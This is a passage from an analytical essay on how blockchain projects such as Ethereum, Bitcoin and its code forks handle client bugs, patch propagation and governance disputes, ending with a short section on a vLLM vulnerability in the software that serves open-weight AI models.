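If the client only crashes, it can stop finality but cannot finalize anything wrong. The table assumes that everyone else votes, but about 3% of the stake usually doesn't, so a client with a little over 30% of the stake can halt finality.

Blocks continue to appear without finality, but exchanges can no longer be sure that a deposit will stand. After four epochs the protocol begins an "inactivity leak", which takes stake from validators who are not voting on the chain. After *t* epochs a missing validator has about e^(−*t*²/2²⁵) of its original stake. If half of the stake is missing, the other half amounts to two thirds of the total once the missing validators have lost half of theirs. That takes

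*t* = √(2²⁵ × ln 2) ≈ 4,800 epochs,

or about three weeks. The leak lets Ethereum recover if many validators disappear for good. But in an even split between two chains, each side looks absent to the other, so after three weeks both chains would finalize. Developers would have to reunite them before then.

### Holesky, February 2025

Holesky was a public test network where developers and companies rehearsed upgrades. At 21:55 UTC on 24 February 2025, it activated an upgrade called Pectra, which required execution clients to list new validators' deposits in each block. Clients find these deposits using the address of the deposit contract, which differs from network to network. Geth, Nethermind and Besu had the wrong address for Holesky, as Beiko and Havel (2025) explain in *Holešky Pectra Incident Post-Mortem*. When somebody made a deposit, these three clients missed it and accepted a block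 that left it out, while Erigon and Reth rejected the block.

At 22:44, 65% of the stake was voting for the invalid chain, just short of two thirds. ChainSafe's *Lodestar Holesky Rescue Retrospective* describes what happened next. ChainSafe, which develops Lodestar, ran validators with about 6% of the stake, but many were offline because of an unrelated bug. Its engineers hurried to restart them to help the upgrade finalize. But all of these validators relied on Geth, so they voted for the invalid chain, which became justified with 71% of the stake. The Lighthouse team had already switched off its own validators to prevent finality, and ChainSafe did the same at 23:24. The invalid chain never became final.

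The validators could not simply move to the valid chain. Ethereum punishes contradictory votes by slashing, which takes part of a validator's stake and expels the validator. For example, a validator may not cast a vote that spans one of its earlier votes. Suppose the chains split after checkpoint 9, and a validator votes on the invalid chain for the link from 10 to 11. To return, it has to vote from the last shared checkpoint to a recent one, say from 9 to 20. That vote spans the earlier one, so the protocol slashes the validator.

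Three days after the split, the valid chain had only about 10% of the stake, according to Galaxy's *Ethereum All Core Developers Execution Call #206 Writeup* (2025). On that call, developers agreed to turn off the software that stops validators from casting such votes, so that many would return and accept slashing at the same time. Saulius Grigaitis, who works on the client Grandine, said this needed "too much coordination" because each client protected validators differently. Beiko and Havel report that the plan failed. Operators rejoined gradually, and finality returned on 10 March, after two weeks. By then so many validators were waiting to leave that companies could not use Holesky to test the full process of joining and leaving. In *Holesky and Hoodi Testnet Updates*, Beiko (2025) expected the queue to take about a year to clear, so developers replaced the network.

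Corrected nodes had trouble finding the valid chain because consensus clients ignore blocks that do not build on the justified checkpoint. Seri-Levi's *The Pectra Holesky Incident* describes an option that the Lighthouse team added to reject a specified block and every block built on it. Teams also shared lists of nodes known to be on the valid chain. The protocol would have led nodes to the wrong chain, so people had to agree on the right one and enter it by hand.

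One participant in the call, Radek, objected that none of this could work on the main network, where owners would not accept slashing for most of the stake and nobody would wait three weeks for finality. The objection is serious. If the owners of most of the stake stood to lose money by returning to the valid chain, they would have a strong motive to demand that everyone adopt the invalid one instead.

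Holesky also exposed a weak assumption behind client diversity, that clients written by different teams won't share the same mistake. Three of the five execution clients did. *How the MEV Supply Chain Reacts to Circuit Breakers*, by dataalways, reports that of 377 blocks built during a disruption on the main network in December 2025, Geth built 46%, Nethermind 31%, Besu 17% and Reth 4%. If these figures reflect the shares of stake, a mistake common to Geth and Nethermind alone would be enough to finalize an invalid chain.

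### Prysm, December 2025

That disruption began at about 02:45 UTC on 4 December 2025, a few hours after an upgrade called Fusaka, and it affected only Prysm. Some validators that had fallen behind were voting for an old block. To check each vote, Prysm rebuilt the chain's state at that block. Some nodes tried to do this more than 700 times at once and became too slow to serve their validators, according to *Mainnet postmortems* by Offchain Labs, which develops Prysm.

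The team heard about the problem at 03:30 and announced a fix at 04:34. The installed version already contained code that avoided the rebuilding, so operators only had to restart it with an extra setting. Participation was back above 95% by 07:12. Over 42 epochs, about four and a half hours, validators missed 248 of 1,344 blocks and lost roughly 382 ether in rewards.

Participation never fell below 75%, so Ethereum continued to finalize. *Post Fusaka issues summary* reports that participation dropped by about 20 percentage points, from 97% to 77%, and that this was roughly Prysm's share. With participation otherwise the same, finality would have stopped if Prysm's share had been 50% larger.

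A very similar problem had stopped finality in May 2023. Old votes overloaded the Teku client and also Prysm, which then had about 33% of the network. Participation fell as low as 30.7%, and finality paused for four epochs one day and nine the next, before the network recovered without intervention. The Lighthouse client stayed up because it discarded those votes. Offchain Labs conceded that this was the better choice in this case, but argued that in a real chain split Lighthouse would have stopped passing on votes that other nodes needed. The two teams had prepared for different emergencies, and counting bugs misses this benefit of having several teams.

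Client shares became more uneven after the Prysm failure. Offchain Labs cites an estimate that Lighthouse had more than 56% of the network eight days later. At that share, a similar fault in Lighthouse would stop finality, and with another 11 percentage points Lighthouse could finalize an invalid chain alone. It is sensible for an operator to leave a client that has failed, but if most of them switch to the same replacement, the next failure will be worse.

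### Flaws found in 2026

The security firm CertiK found flaws in Besu that could make nodes unstable. *Open-Source Ethereum Execution Client Hyperledger Besu Resolves Security Vulnerability* (Faridi, 2026) reports that Besu's developers released a fix on 27 July 2026 and published the details 18 days later. *Ethereum Gossipsub Bug Reveals Security Risks Beyond Consensus* (Smith, 2026), published in October, describes a flaw that a researcher found with the help of AI. It let an attacker remotely crash nodes through gossipsub, the system that consensus clients use to pass messages to one another. If several clients use the same library, a flaw in it can stop them all, even if their developers wrote the rest of the code independently.

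On 9 November Sigma Prime, which develops Lighthouse, released a high-priority security update. It did not describe the flaws or say when it would, as EconoTimes reported in *Sigma Prime Flags Lighthouse Beacon-Node Security Patch as High Priority* (2026). If Lighthouse is still as widely used as it was in December 2025, this secrecy matters more than it did for Besu, because an attacker who crashed every Lighthouse node would stop finality, while crashing every Besu node probably would not.

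### The case for a single client

Many Bitcoin developers think a second client does more harm than good. In June 2010 Nakamoto wrote on the Bitcoin forum that all nodes had to get identical results in lockstep, and that a second implementation "would be a menace to the network". In 2022, btcd, an independently written Bitcoin client, twice rejected valid blocks because of a size limit that Bitcoin Core did not apply, and many Lightning nodes that relied on btcd's code stopped following the chain.

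A calculation supports Nakamoto. Suppose each client independently has a 5% chance per year of misjudging a block. With one client, there is a 5% chance that the whole network makes a mistake, but every node makes the same one, so the network doesn't split. With five clients, the chance that at least one disagrees with the others is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. Adding clients therefore makes failures more frequent, but each failure affects fewer people.

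If every node had run Geth in November 2016, the network would not have split. Geth's treatment of the deleted accounts would have become the rule, and perhaps nobody would have noticed. Relying on a single client would have had a worse result on Holesky, where all nodes would have ignored a new validator's deposit. It would be worse still for Bitcoin's 2018 inflation flaw, because if every node ran the flawed client, none would reject counterfeit coins.

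In Bitcoin, if most of the hash power accepts an invalid block, the nodes that correctly reject it end up on the slower chain, and a faulty client can harm its users no matter how few people run it. Under Ethereum's two-thirds rule, some disagreements between clients pause finality, which gives people time to find out which client is right. Operators can make a pause more likely by running several clients and voting only when enough of them agree. *Majority Fork Protection Through Distributed Validator Technology* proposes a version of this. After Holesky, ChainSafe decided to divide its validators equally among all five execution clients.

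For Ethereum, the argument for several clients is better than the argument for one, but only if no client has more than about 30% of the stake. The Prysm failure shows how well this arrangement can work. In the most recent figures here, from December 2025, Geth and Lighthouse were both well above that level, so Ethereum had the extra bugs and coordination of having many clients but only part of the protection.

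## How slowly fixes reach copied blockchain code

Litecoin, Dogecoin and hundreds of other currencies began as copies of Bitcoin's code, and several newer networks copied Ethereum's Geth client. When Bitcoin's developers fix a flaw, they fix it only in their own client. The maintainers of each copy have to notice the fix, add it to their own version and publish a release before that currency's node operators can install it.

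### Finding out when a patch arrived

A fork's public code makes it hard to tell when the fork received a patch. Most of these projects track changes with Git, a program that stores each one as a dated commit. To catch up with Bitcoin, maintainers often rebase, which means Git takes a recent version of Bitcoin's code and reapplies the fork's own changes on top. Bitcoin's commits, including patches, keep their original dates, while the fork's own commits get the date of the rebase.

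Suppose Bitcoin's developers wrote a patch in March 2015, and a fork's maintainers rebased in January 2016 and again in 2018. The fork's history now contains a patch dated March 2015, followed by the fork's own commits, all dated 2018. It no longer shows that the fork received the patch in January 2016.

Andreina, Marson and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating Patch Propagation Times across (Blockchain) Forks*, used a tool called GitWatch to estimate when patches reached forks. Git eventually deletes the commits that a rebase replaces, but GitHub, which hosts these projects' code, still returns the details of an old commit to anyone who has its hash. GitWatch collects the hashes from GH Archive, a public log of GitHub activity since 2011, and rebuilds the fork's full history. It then makes three estimates of the patch's delay, based on the fork's first commit built on top of the patch, the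 first logged event with such a commit, and the first release that includes the patch, and reports the shortest.

Using the earliest trace of a change that any method finds makes the forks look faster than they were. Dogecoin's release notes show that it took 958 days to release BIP 65, a soft fork, but the study reports 147 days because one of the other methods found an earlier trace of the change. GitWatch can also overstate delays. If maintainers wrote their own fix and rebased years later, it finds only the rebase.

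Andreina and colleagues tracked 47 Bitcoin patches, most of them for security flaws, in five other currencies. For each currency, the counts below leave out flaws that Bitcoin had fixed before that currency existed.

| Currency | Patches found | Average delay after Bitcoin's patch |
|---|---|---|
| Litecoin | 41 of 42 | 115 days |
| Dogecoin | 23 of 28 | 185 days |
| Dash | 21 of 28 | 188 days |
| Monacoin | 26 of 28 | 503 days |
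| DigiByte | 25 of 28 | 520 days |

Individual delays ranged from less than a day to three years. Litecoin had inherited the database lock limit that split Bitcoin in March 2013 and took 60 days to adopt the fix. The averages cover only patches that GitWatch found, so Dash's average, which leaves out seven missing patches, may understate its delays.

Often the delay had little to do with how serious the flaw was. DigiByte adopted one patch from February 2014 after 1,089 days, another from April 2014 after 1,030 days and a third from November 2015 after 437 days. These delays all end within the same few days in early February 2017, so DigiByte apparently took all three patches in one large update. The April 2014 patch was for Heartbleed, a notorious flaw in a widely used encryption library. Andreina and colleagues saw similar batches in Monacoin. If a project catches up every three years,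 fixes arrive 18 months late on average, however serious the flaw.

Forks can adopt a fix much faster when their developers know it is urgent. Litecoin, Dash and Monacoin all adopted the fix for CVE-2018-17144, Bitcoin's inflation flaw, within a day of its release. DigiByte took 155 days, and GitWatch did not find the fix in Dogecoin.

### A security fix disguised as tidying

Bitcoin's developers gave no such warning about CVE-2017-18350. A node can connect to the network through a proxy, another computer that relays its traffic. From 2012 onwards, a malicious proxy could overwrite part of the node's memory and perhaps run its own code on the machine. The flaw threatened only nodes set up to use such a proxy.

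Someone discovered the flaw, CVE-2017-18350, on 21 September 2017. Bitcoin's developers had a patch two days later, added it to the main code on 27 September and released it on 6 November. Dashjr (2019), in *CVE-2017-18350 disclosure*, wrote that they had hidden the patch in a change called "Improve and document SOCKS code". SOCKS is a protocol for connecting through a proxy.

Dogecoin adopted the change after 91 days, DigiByte after 140, and Litecoin and Monacoin after 151. Unless somebody told them privately about the flaw, the maintainers had no reason to hurry and probably received the fix as part of a routine update.

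Dash took about two years to patch the flaw. Andreina and colleagues date its patch to 19 November 2019, which they say was five months after the flaw became public. But they count from 22 June 2019, when Dashjr (2019), in *PSA*, only listed the affected versions and said details would follow. The details came out on 8 November, 11 days before the patch date they give. The study's own table gives a delay of 727 days, which would instead put the patch in September, before the details were public. Dash's users may therefore have had little or no exposure to a fully published flaw. Still, Dash's maintainers could have known from the June notice that their version was vulnerable, and they left it unfixed for at least three months.

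### The flaws that remained

GitWatch measures how late fixes arrive. In *BlockScope*, Yi, Fang and colleagues (2022) looked for missing fixes in 16 popular code forks, 11 of Bitcoin and five of Ethereum. They searched the forks for flaws that 32 Bitcoin patches and six Ethereum patches had fixed in the original code.

For each patch, BlockScope finds the part of the fork's code that most resembles the lines around the patch, then compares it with the lines the patch deleted and the lines it added. If the code looks more like the deleted lines, the flaw is probably still there. BlockScope measures similarity because maintainers rename variables and insert lines of their own. It found 101 previously unknown flaws in 13 of the 16 projects, while an older tool that needed exact matches found 57. Dogecoin had 16 and Ravencoin 14, nearly half of the Bitcoin flaws tested. Qtum, Avalanche and Polygon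 had none.

The researchers found nine more flaws by hand and traced how all 110 had entered the forks:

- In 41 cases, the flaw was already in the code when the project copied it.
- In 25 cases, maintainers later copied an update that contained the flaw, but missed the correction.
- In 44 cases, no single change was to blame. The flaw came from a poor design or from several changes together. One function, for example, combined several people's transactions without shuffling them, so an observer could tell which payments belonged together.

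The flaw CVE-2021-3401 let an attacker make a Bitcoin wallet load malicious code by adding instructions to the command that opens it. Dash, Ravencoin and Bitcoin Gold had the flaw from the start, and Dogecoin and DigiByte copied it later. Bitcoin's fix had been public since August 2019, 18 months before anyone disclosed the flaw. Yi and colleagues still exploited it in all five projects, and demonstrated this harmlessly by reversing the layout of Dogecoin's wallet window.

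Old code is not always more dangerous, though, because a fork that stops updating misses new flaws as well as new fixes. BlockScope wrongly flagged four projects for a flaw that could exhaust a node's memory. They lacked Bitcoin's fix, but they had never copied the change that introduced the flaw.

Yi and colleagues also measured delays for flaws that the forks had already fixed, counting from Bitcoin's patch to the fork's release. Bitcoin released 80% of the patches within 200 days. DigiByte matched that pace and Qtum was the next fastest, but Bitcoin Cash, Litecoin, Dash and Bitcoin Gold each released fewer than a fifth of their fixes within 200 days. Most of Dash's fixes took more than 800 days. Ethereum's forks released half of theirs within about 100 days and all within 500, though there were only 16 cases. Ethereum's own developers needed at most 22 days.

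DigiByte is the slowest currency in GitWatch and the fastest in BlockScope, most likely because the studies cover different years. Many of GitWatch's patches predate DigiByte's big update of February 2017, while BlockScope's begin in June 2017. GitWatch's figures for later flaws mostly agree with BlockScope's. DigiByte adopted fixes for two flaws from 2017 and 2018 after 140 and 106 days, while Dash took 727 and 380 days. But DigiByte's result in BlockScope covers only the 14 fixes it had released, and it was still missing 11 others. With so few projects and patches, neither ranking is much help in predicting how a currency will handle its next flaw.

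### What maintainers did when someone told them

Yi and colleagues reported all 110 flaws to the projects. By late July 2022, maintainers had fixed 30, accepted another 10 and acknowledged 34 without promising a fix. They had rejected four and had not replied about the other 32. Dogecoin fixed 11 of its 16. DigiByte answered none of its 11 reports, including the one about CVE-2021-3401, and Bitcoin Cash and Optimism didn't answer either.

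Maintainers were more likely to fix a flaw that had a number in the public CVE catalogue. Dogecoin's developers quickly released a new version after fixing two such flaws and left others on their to-do list. Serious flaws are more likely to get a number, so the number itself may explain only part of the difference. Only four of the 32 Bitcoin patches had one, so a maintainer who watched only the catalogue would have missed the other 28.

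A larger survey, *Attack of the Clones* (Choi, Choi and colleagues, 2022), checked 510 currencies for 11 flaws that Bitcoin had fixed. About 81% still had at least one, and the mean time to fix a flaw was 238 days. However, by September 2021, 62% of these currencies had left the market, lost their public code or appeared on lists of scams and dead coins. Some of the flaws were also in encryption software that most currencies barely use. The 81% figure is therefore a better measure of poor maintenance than of danger to people's money.

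### A quarter of all pigeoncoins

Owners of one currency, Pigeoncoin, lost money because of the inflation flaw of September 2018. The flaw let miners create extra coins only in currencies whose code came from Bitcoin's version 0.15 or later, including Pigeoncoin, which ranked outside the top 1,000 currencies.

On 26 September, nine days after Bitcoin's patch became public and six days after Bitcoin Core described the flaw in full, an attacker used it to create 235 million pigeoncoins. CoinDesk's *'Bitcoin Bug' Exploited on Crypto Fork as Attacker Prints 235 Million Pigeoncoins* reported that they were worth about $15,000 and amounted to about a quarter of the coins in public trading. CryptoBridge, one of the few exchanges that listed the currency, suspended trading. Pigeoncoin's developers then copied Bitcoin's patch and told mining pools and exchanges to upgrade immediately.

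The Next Web's *Hackers exploit Bitcoin inflation bug to print 235M fake Pigeoncoins* (2018) called the Pigeoncoin attack the first successful use of the flaw outside a test network. Scott Roberts, a cryptocurrency developer, told CoinDesk they knew of no other victim. But Choi and colleagues found that 27 of the 510 currencies they studied still lacked the fix in code downloaded up to a year later. Pigeoncoin probably went unpatched because nobody was watching for the fix. A usable patch was probably available to its developers, since Litecoin had adopted it within a day.

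### Could software carry the fixes across?

Newer studies suggest that fixes are also slow to reach copies of other open-source software. In *Did You Forkget It?*, Lefeuvre, Reux and colleagues (2025) traced known flaws from 7,162 projects into 2.2 million forks, an average of 432 per project, although the median was only five. They examined 195 suspected flaws in popular, active forks and judged that 135 were still unfixed. Maintainers replied about 13 and confirmed nine. The maintainers of a Sony phone project fixed theirs within days, but most replies came from maintainers who said they lacked the resources.

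In *Mind the Gap*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) followed individual changes through families of forks. Waiting for forks to adopt changes from the original project accounted for 73% of the total delay, far more than writing and reviewing the changes.

Automated tools can do some of this work. *Benchmarking Automated Security Patch Backporting* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested five on real security patches. The best used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and cost 38 cents per patch. It correctly moved 63% of patches from one project to another. Across all types of cases, it succeeded with 85% of patches that needed no changes, but only 24% of those that needed restructuring to fit the other code. *BackportBench* (2025) also found that AI agents did better than older porting methods. Models have improved so much since GPT-4o that much higher success rates are probably possible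 now.

Maintainers still have to accept a patch before it can fix their project. Zhu and colleagues sent 73 proposed changes to other projects, and maintainers had merged three by the time the paper was written. GitHub's anti-abuse systems then restricted the researchers' accounts. Those systems help protect projects, since a maintainer who accepts automated patches from strangers could easily accept a malicious one. Zhu and colleagues now publish their findings, which helps only the projects whose maintainers check them.

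These studies of forks cover only public code, and none measured how long operators took to install the fixes. *Who Patches the Lightning Network?* (2026) cites surveys of Ethereum in which 68% of Geth nodes were at least two releases behind, and about 40% of Parity nodes were still vulnerable a month after a security notice. If Litecoin's operators upgraded as slowly as Bitcoin's, who took a median of 40 weeks, a typical Litecoin node would get a fix more than a year after Bitcoin's developers wrote it. Zcash, another code fork of Bitcoin, limits the delay in installing fixes by making old releases expire at each network upgrade.

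### Should Bitcoin's developers warn the forks first?

Andreina and colleagues want developers to tell every forked currency about a flaw before making it public. Publication puts forks at risk, as happened with Pigeoncoin, and Bitcoin's developers have sometimes waited for other currencies before publishing. For example, they delayed releasing the old alert key while they warned currencies that had copied it.

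But each additional recipient could leak the secret. If each has an independent 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of a leak is about 5% with five recipients, 39% with 50 and over 99% with 500. The risk per recipient may well be higher, since some of these currencies are scams and anyone who knows of a serious flaw in Bitcoin can bet on its price falling. The embargo would also have to last until the slowest project was ready. If one project published its patch early, attackers could use it to work out the flaw in the others, including Bitcoin, where far more money is at stake.

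A private warning is worth that risk only if the project will act on it. Bitcoin's developers could reasonably keep a short list of forks that hold a lot of money and have responded quickly before. For everyone else, they could label security fixes on release, with a CVE number and a list of affected versions, as Dashjr's notice of June 2019 eventually did for the proxy flaw. This would show attackers where to look, so it suits flaws that are hard to exploit or that most Bitcoin nodes have already patched. Pigeoncoin would have been too small for the short list, and its developers had not acted six days after full public disclosure.

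## Who holds power in a network without a head

When developers learned of Bitcoin's inflation flaw in 2018, a few of them decided what the patch would contain, what to tell the public and which mining pool to call first. Small groups made similar decisions in the other emergencies, so in practice both networks had a center. But these groups could not install anything on other people's machines, and they often failed to get what they wanted when it depended on miners, exchanges or users. The power to propose a fix is distinct from the power to block it and the power to leave the network.

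| Power | Who held it in Bitcoin | Who held it in Ethereum |
|---|---|---|
| To propose a fix that most operators will see | Bitcoin Core's regular contributors and maintainers | The teams that write the clients |
| To block it | Mining pools for a soft fork; exchanges and other node operators for a hard fork | The client teams, by not implementing it; since 2022 also validators with over a third of the stake, by stopping finality |
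| To leave and keep something of value | Groups with enough miners and an exchange that lists their coin | The same, with validators in place of miners since 2022 |

Anyone can write a patch, but few people can get it into the client that most operators run. That control matters most in an emergency, because an operator who refuses the only available patch stays exposed to the flaw. Refusing a bigger block size or a refund carries no such risk. Anyone can also leave and start a new chain, but it needs people to add blocks and somewhere to sell its coins. Bitcoin Cash and Ethereum Classic had both, while the BIP-110 chain had thousands of nodes but lost its only miners within hours.

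### How few people write the changes

In *Egalitarian Society or Benevolent Dictatorship* (2018), Azouvi, Maller and Meiklejohn used public records to count the contributors to Bitcoin's and Ethereum's code and improvement proposals. A handful of people accounted for most of the discussion. CoinDesk reported in *Major Blockchains Are Pretty Much Still Centralized, Research Finds* (2018) that one developer had written 7% of the files in Bitcoin Core, and one about 20% of Ethereum's. Buterin was still writing most of Ethereum's major changes.

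The researchers found much the same pattern in two programming languages, Clojure and Rust. Concentrated authorship is therefore normal in open-source projects and is, by itself, weak evidence of who controls them. Counting authors also leaves out anyone who influences a change without writing code or commenting in public.

*Decentralized Crypto Governance?*, by Fracassi, Khoja and Schär, found that ten people had proposed 68% of the core proposals that Ethereum implemented, and that about ten people per client made 80% of the changes to its code. This concentration was slowly falling. Kim, in *Ethereum Governance*, counts more than 7,000 developers working on the platform, but most software built on Ethereum doesn't change its consensus rules.

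Fracassi and colleagues call the process open and transparent because people discuss every proposal in public. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that the Ethereum Foundation discloses little about its operations, and that Bitcoin Core selects its developers opaquely and does not disclose their pay. Both descriptions can be true, because a project can publish all its code without disclosing who pays its developers.

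Critics of Bitcoin Core think that paying developers gives funders hidden power. *The Lever*, a polemical essay by hodlonaut (2026), quotes John Newbery, who said when he helped launch the developer-funding organisation Brink in 2020 that "most protocol developers who I want to see funded are funded". The remark suggests that a few people can influence who works on Bitcoin full time, but not that they choose which changes those developers accept.

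### Pools, staking companies and node operators

Mining is more concentrated than software development. Pools usually put their name in the first transaction of each block, so anyone can count their blocks. In April 2025 the developer b10c looked for pools that were sending their miners the same block contents. Several smaller pools appeared to be using AntPool's. Counting these as part of AntPool, b10c estimated that six pools produced more than 95% of Bitcoin's blocks. The operators of those six pools could therefore have coordinated almost all the miners in an emergency, or delayed almost any soft fork.

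Ethereum's staking is more spread out. Coinbase, the largest single operator, reported in March 2025 that its validators had 11.4% of all staked ether. The staking service Lido had roughly a quarter during that year, but divided it among dozens of operators. No single company had enough stake to deliberately stop the network from finalizing blocks, but a bug in Lighthouse, the client software that more than half of the network was using in December 2025, could have stopped it. The owners of that stake depend on Lighthouse's developers to write correct code, even though the developers don't control the stake.

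Bitcoin node operators have recently shown that they will switch clients. Bitcoin Knots grew from about 2% of publicly reachable nodes at the start of 2025 to about a fifth that autumn, mostly because people objected to Bitcoin Core's plan to relax its limit on data embedded in transactions. These counts are uncertain because they rely on the name each node announces, and one person can run many nodes. The shift was still large, but it did not stop Bitcoin Core from releasing the change in October.

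None of these measures gives an overall ranking. *Decentralization in Bitcoin and Ethereum Networks* (Gencer, Basu and colleagues, 2018) compared the two networks' nodes, connections and resistance to attack, and found that neither was better on every count.

### Do developers rule, or do nodes?

De Filippi and Loveluck (2016), in *The invisible politics of Bitcoin*, distinguish governance by the infrastructure from governance of the infrastructure. The protocol governs users automatically, for instance by making nodes reject a double spend, but people have to govern the protocol itself. In Bitcoin, those people were a few unelected developers whose authority rested on expertise and reputation. Nakamoto had handed control of the code to Andresen, who shared it with four others.

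De Filippi and Loveluck argue that these developers made political choices while presenting them as technical ones. Their main example is the block size dispute, which involved a choice between keeping payments cheap and keeping nodes cheap to run. They conclude that Bitcoin was "highly centralised and undemocratic" and needed some institution to hold developers to account.

Soon after De Filippi and Loveluck published, miners held up SegWit for most of a year, which counts against the stronger part of their claim, that developers rule Bitcoin. *An Empirical Study on Governance in Bitcoin's Consensus Evolution* takes the opposite view, that concentrated development and mining matter little because the consensus mechanism and social norms restrict what anyone can change. However, this is the study's starting hypothesis. De Filippi and Loveluck also acknowledge that users can veto a change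 by refusing to run it. Their argument works better as a description of who sets the agenda, since users can only accept or refuse changes that someone has written.

Miller and a co-author drew on the same dispute in *Bitcoin faces a crossroads, needs an effective decision-making process* to argue that "structurelessness is a myth" because, without formal rules, miners stayed silent while well-connected companies could talk to developers privately. They suggested an advisory board, non-binding polls of miners, coin owners and node operators, and agreement on how to weigh competing interests before debating a particular change. But someone would have to choose the board, and De Filippi and Loveluck expected Bitcoin's users to reject any central body, since Bitcoin was created to avoid them.

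Many Bitcoin users believe instead that node operators hold the power, because each operator chooses the software that decides which blocks are valid. The failure of SegWit2x supports this view. BIP-110 is the best evidence against it, because miners could ignore the thousands of nodes that enforced it. A node's refusal to accept a block matters to miners only if they need its operator's business.

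### Should coin owners vote?

Some newer blockchains let coin owners vote on changes and then apply the result automatically. In the 2017 essay that discussed Carbonvote, Buterin called this tightly coupled voting and argued for a loosely coupled system. Coin votes, developers' calls, user polls and established norms would each show people what others wanted. Each operator would still decide whether to install the change, so an attacker who bought the outcome of one coin vote would not control the network.

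Vlad Zamfir, then an Ethereum researcher, made a related argument that year in *Against on-chain governance*. A node operator normally has to act to accept a hard fork. If nodes apply the result of a vote automatically, an operator has to act to refuse it, so power moves from people who run nodes to people who own coins. Coin ownership is usually very unequal. Brookings' *The hidden danger of re-centralization in blockchain platforms* cites research by Bakos and Halaburda finding that large holders often gain disproportionate control of such votes.

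Zamfir's opponents can answer that a vote at least has a known electorate and a published count. Informal governance also has insiders, and outsiders may not know who they are. Buterin's version has a similar weakness, because someone has to decide what conflicting signals mean. In July 2016 the Geth team made that decision in advance by tying its default setting to the Carbonvote result.

Buterin's "social layer" is the people who uphold a network's priorities and can change its rules. In The Block's *Here's how Ethereum's governance was reshaped after The DAO attack* (2024), the pseudonymous commentator Gwart objects that the only true way to learn what a community thinks is to see where its members invest. Prices are harder to fake than opinions on a call. But the two coins that result from a split have separate prices only once people can trade both, usually after the split developers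 are trying to avoid.

### Can developers owe someone a patch?

If a few developers have power over other people's money, the law might hold them responsible for how they use it. Angela Walch, an American law professor, argued in *In Code(rs) We Trust* (2019) that the leading developers of a public blockchain resemble fiduciaries, such as trustees, who have to put someone else's interests first. She reasoned that owners cannot judge the code themselves and have to rely on developers who make important decisions for them, sometimes in secret.

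The main problem with treating developers as trustees is that owners want different things. A trustee owes loyalty to people with a common interest in the trust. In 2016, investors in The DAO wanted a refund and other ether owners wanted an unalterable record, so no developer could have been loyal to both groups. Unpaid contributors might also leave if a mistake could cost them everything they own.

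An English case, *Tulip Trading v van der Laan*, came close to testing the idea. Tulip was a company belonging to Craig Wright, an Australian who claimed to be Nakamoto. The company said it owned about 111,000 bitcoins, then worth several billion dollars, and had lost the keys when hackers broke into Wright's computer in 2020. It sued developers of Bitcoin and of several currencies split from it, including Wladimir van der Laan, a former lead maintainer of Bitcoin Core. Tulip argued that the developers owed it a patch to restore its control of the coins.

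In Bitcoin, such a patch would have been a hard fork, because old nodes reject any payment without a valid signature from the original key. In 2022 the High Court stopped the case early. The judge did not think owners could realistically be said to have entrusted their property to a changing group of developers.

The Court of Appeal reversed this in February 2023, finding Tulip's argument serious enough for a trial. It did not decide whether the developers owed Tulip a duty. Lord Justice Birss reasoned that the developers who control a network's main code are an identifiable group, and that they make decisions on owners' behalf whenever they accept or reject a fix. He acknowledged that a ruling for Tulip would significantly extend the law, but he thought there was much to be said for such a duty if Bitcoin's decentralised governance was a myth.

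In March 2024 the High Court ruled in another case that Wright was not Nakamoto, and it later found that he had forged documents on a large scale. Tulip dropped its claim that spring, before the trial, so the court never decided whether developers have any such duty.

A court that found developers had a duty could have ordered them to write the patch, but it could not have made thousands of operators in other countries install it. A narrower duty not to sabotage the code or exploit flaws they know about would be easier to justify, because developers could fulfil it alone. Legal uncertainty can also affect what developers do. In February 2018 Yoichi Hirai, an editor of Ethereum's improvement proposals, resigned over EIP-867, a plan to make lost funds easier to recover, because he feared that processing it might break Japanese law.

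### The removal of a BIP editor

Bitcoin's improvement proposals (BIPs) also have editors, and in August 2026 five of the six had to decide whether to keep the other, Luke Dashjr. He had held the position for years and was the only editor until April 2024. Blockspace reports that by early 2024, submissions had gone unreviewed for months and some proposals could not get a number. In *Adding New BIP Editors*, Chow (2024) asked the developers' mailing list to consider more editors. One participant thought Dashjr should choose them, but others put forward candidates, and five joined him.

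On 9 August, the day after the BIP-110 chain split, Murch proposed removing Dashjr as a BIP editor. In the pull request for the change, *process* (2026), Murch accused him of favouring his own side. Dashjr had tried to give BIP-110 its number on Twitter before the mailing list had discussed it, and had merged an update to the proposal within minutes. Yet he had written fewer than 1% of the editors' comments since April 2024. In *Motion to remove Luke Dashjr from BIP Editors* (2026), Dashjr called the accusations false and said Murch should be removed instead. Olaoluwa Osuntokun, another editor, supported the motion but said its purpose was not to punish anyone for advocating a fork.

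The editors removed Dashjr about 26 hours after the proposal. According to The Defiant's *Bitcoin's BIP Editors Remove Luke Dashjr Two Days After BIP-110 Fork Stalled*, they did this by revoking his permissions on GitHub and deleting one line from BIP 3, the document that lists the editors. There was no written procedure. Lopp, who supported the removal, wrote on the mailing list, "This isn't a democracy and I have no vote". Antoine Riard, a developer who also supported it, thought Dashjr should have had at least two weeks to answer, and wanted BIP 3 to require neutrality.

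Riard had a good point about the speed. BIP 3 requires at least a month of open discussion before anyone changes the process it describes. The editors could reply that they were only correcting a list, since Dashjr had already lost his access. But then no rule covered the decision to revoke that access, and Murch, who proposed the removal, had also written BIP 3. The case against Dashjr was strong enough to withstand two weeks of discussion, and nothing about the editor's job made his removal urgent.

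An editor can number a proposal, merge its text or leave it waiting. In 2021, when Dashjr was the only editor, he disagreed with the activation settings for Taproot, a soft fork, and delayed adding them to its proposal. Taproot still took effect that November. In 2026 his help as an editor got BIP-110 published faster, but that did not persuade miners to enforce it.

Dashjr had more influence through his other positions. He led Ocean, the mining pool that had backed BIP-110, until he announced a sabbatical minutes before the editors confirmed his removal. He is still the lead maintainer of Bitcoin Knots, which included the BIP-110 rules in its May releases. The editors have no say over Knots, and users who want a different maintainer have to install a different client.

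## What it takes to fix an open-weight model

Bitcoin's developers fixed the 2018 inflation flaw by restoring one check, and any programmer could read the new lines and see why they worked. Some flaws in AI models are just as easy to locate because they are in the ordinary software that runs the model. Others are in the weights, and nobody can identify which numbers cause them.

### Where the flaw is

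The software that runs a model can have flaws of its own. Many companies serve open-weight models with vLLM. From version 0.6.5, one of its optional components accepted data from other machines in a format that can contain executable code, so an attacker who could reach that connection could take over the server. vLLM's maintainers fixed the flaw, publicly catalogued as CVE-2025-32444, in version 0.8.5, which operators can install whatever model they use.

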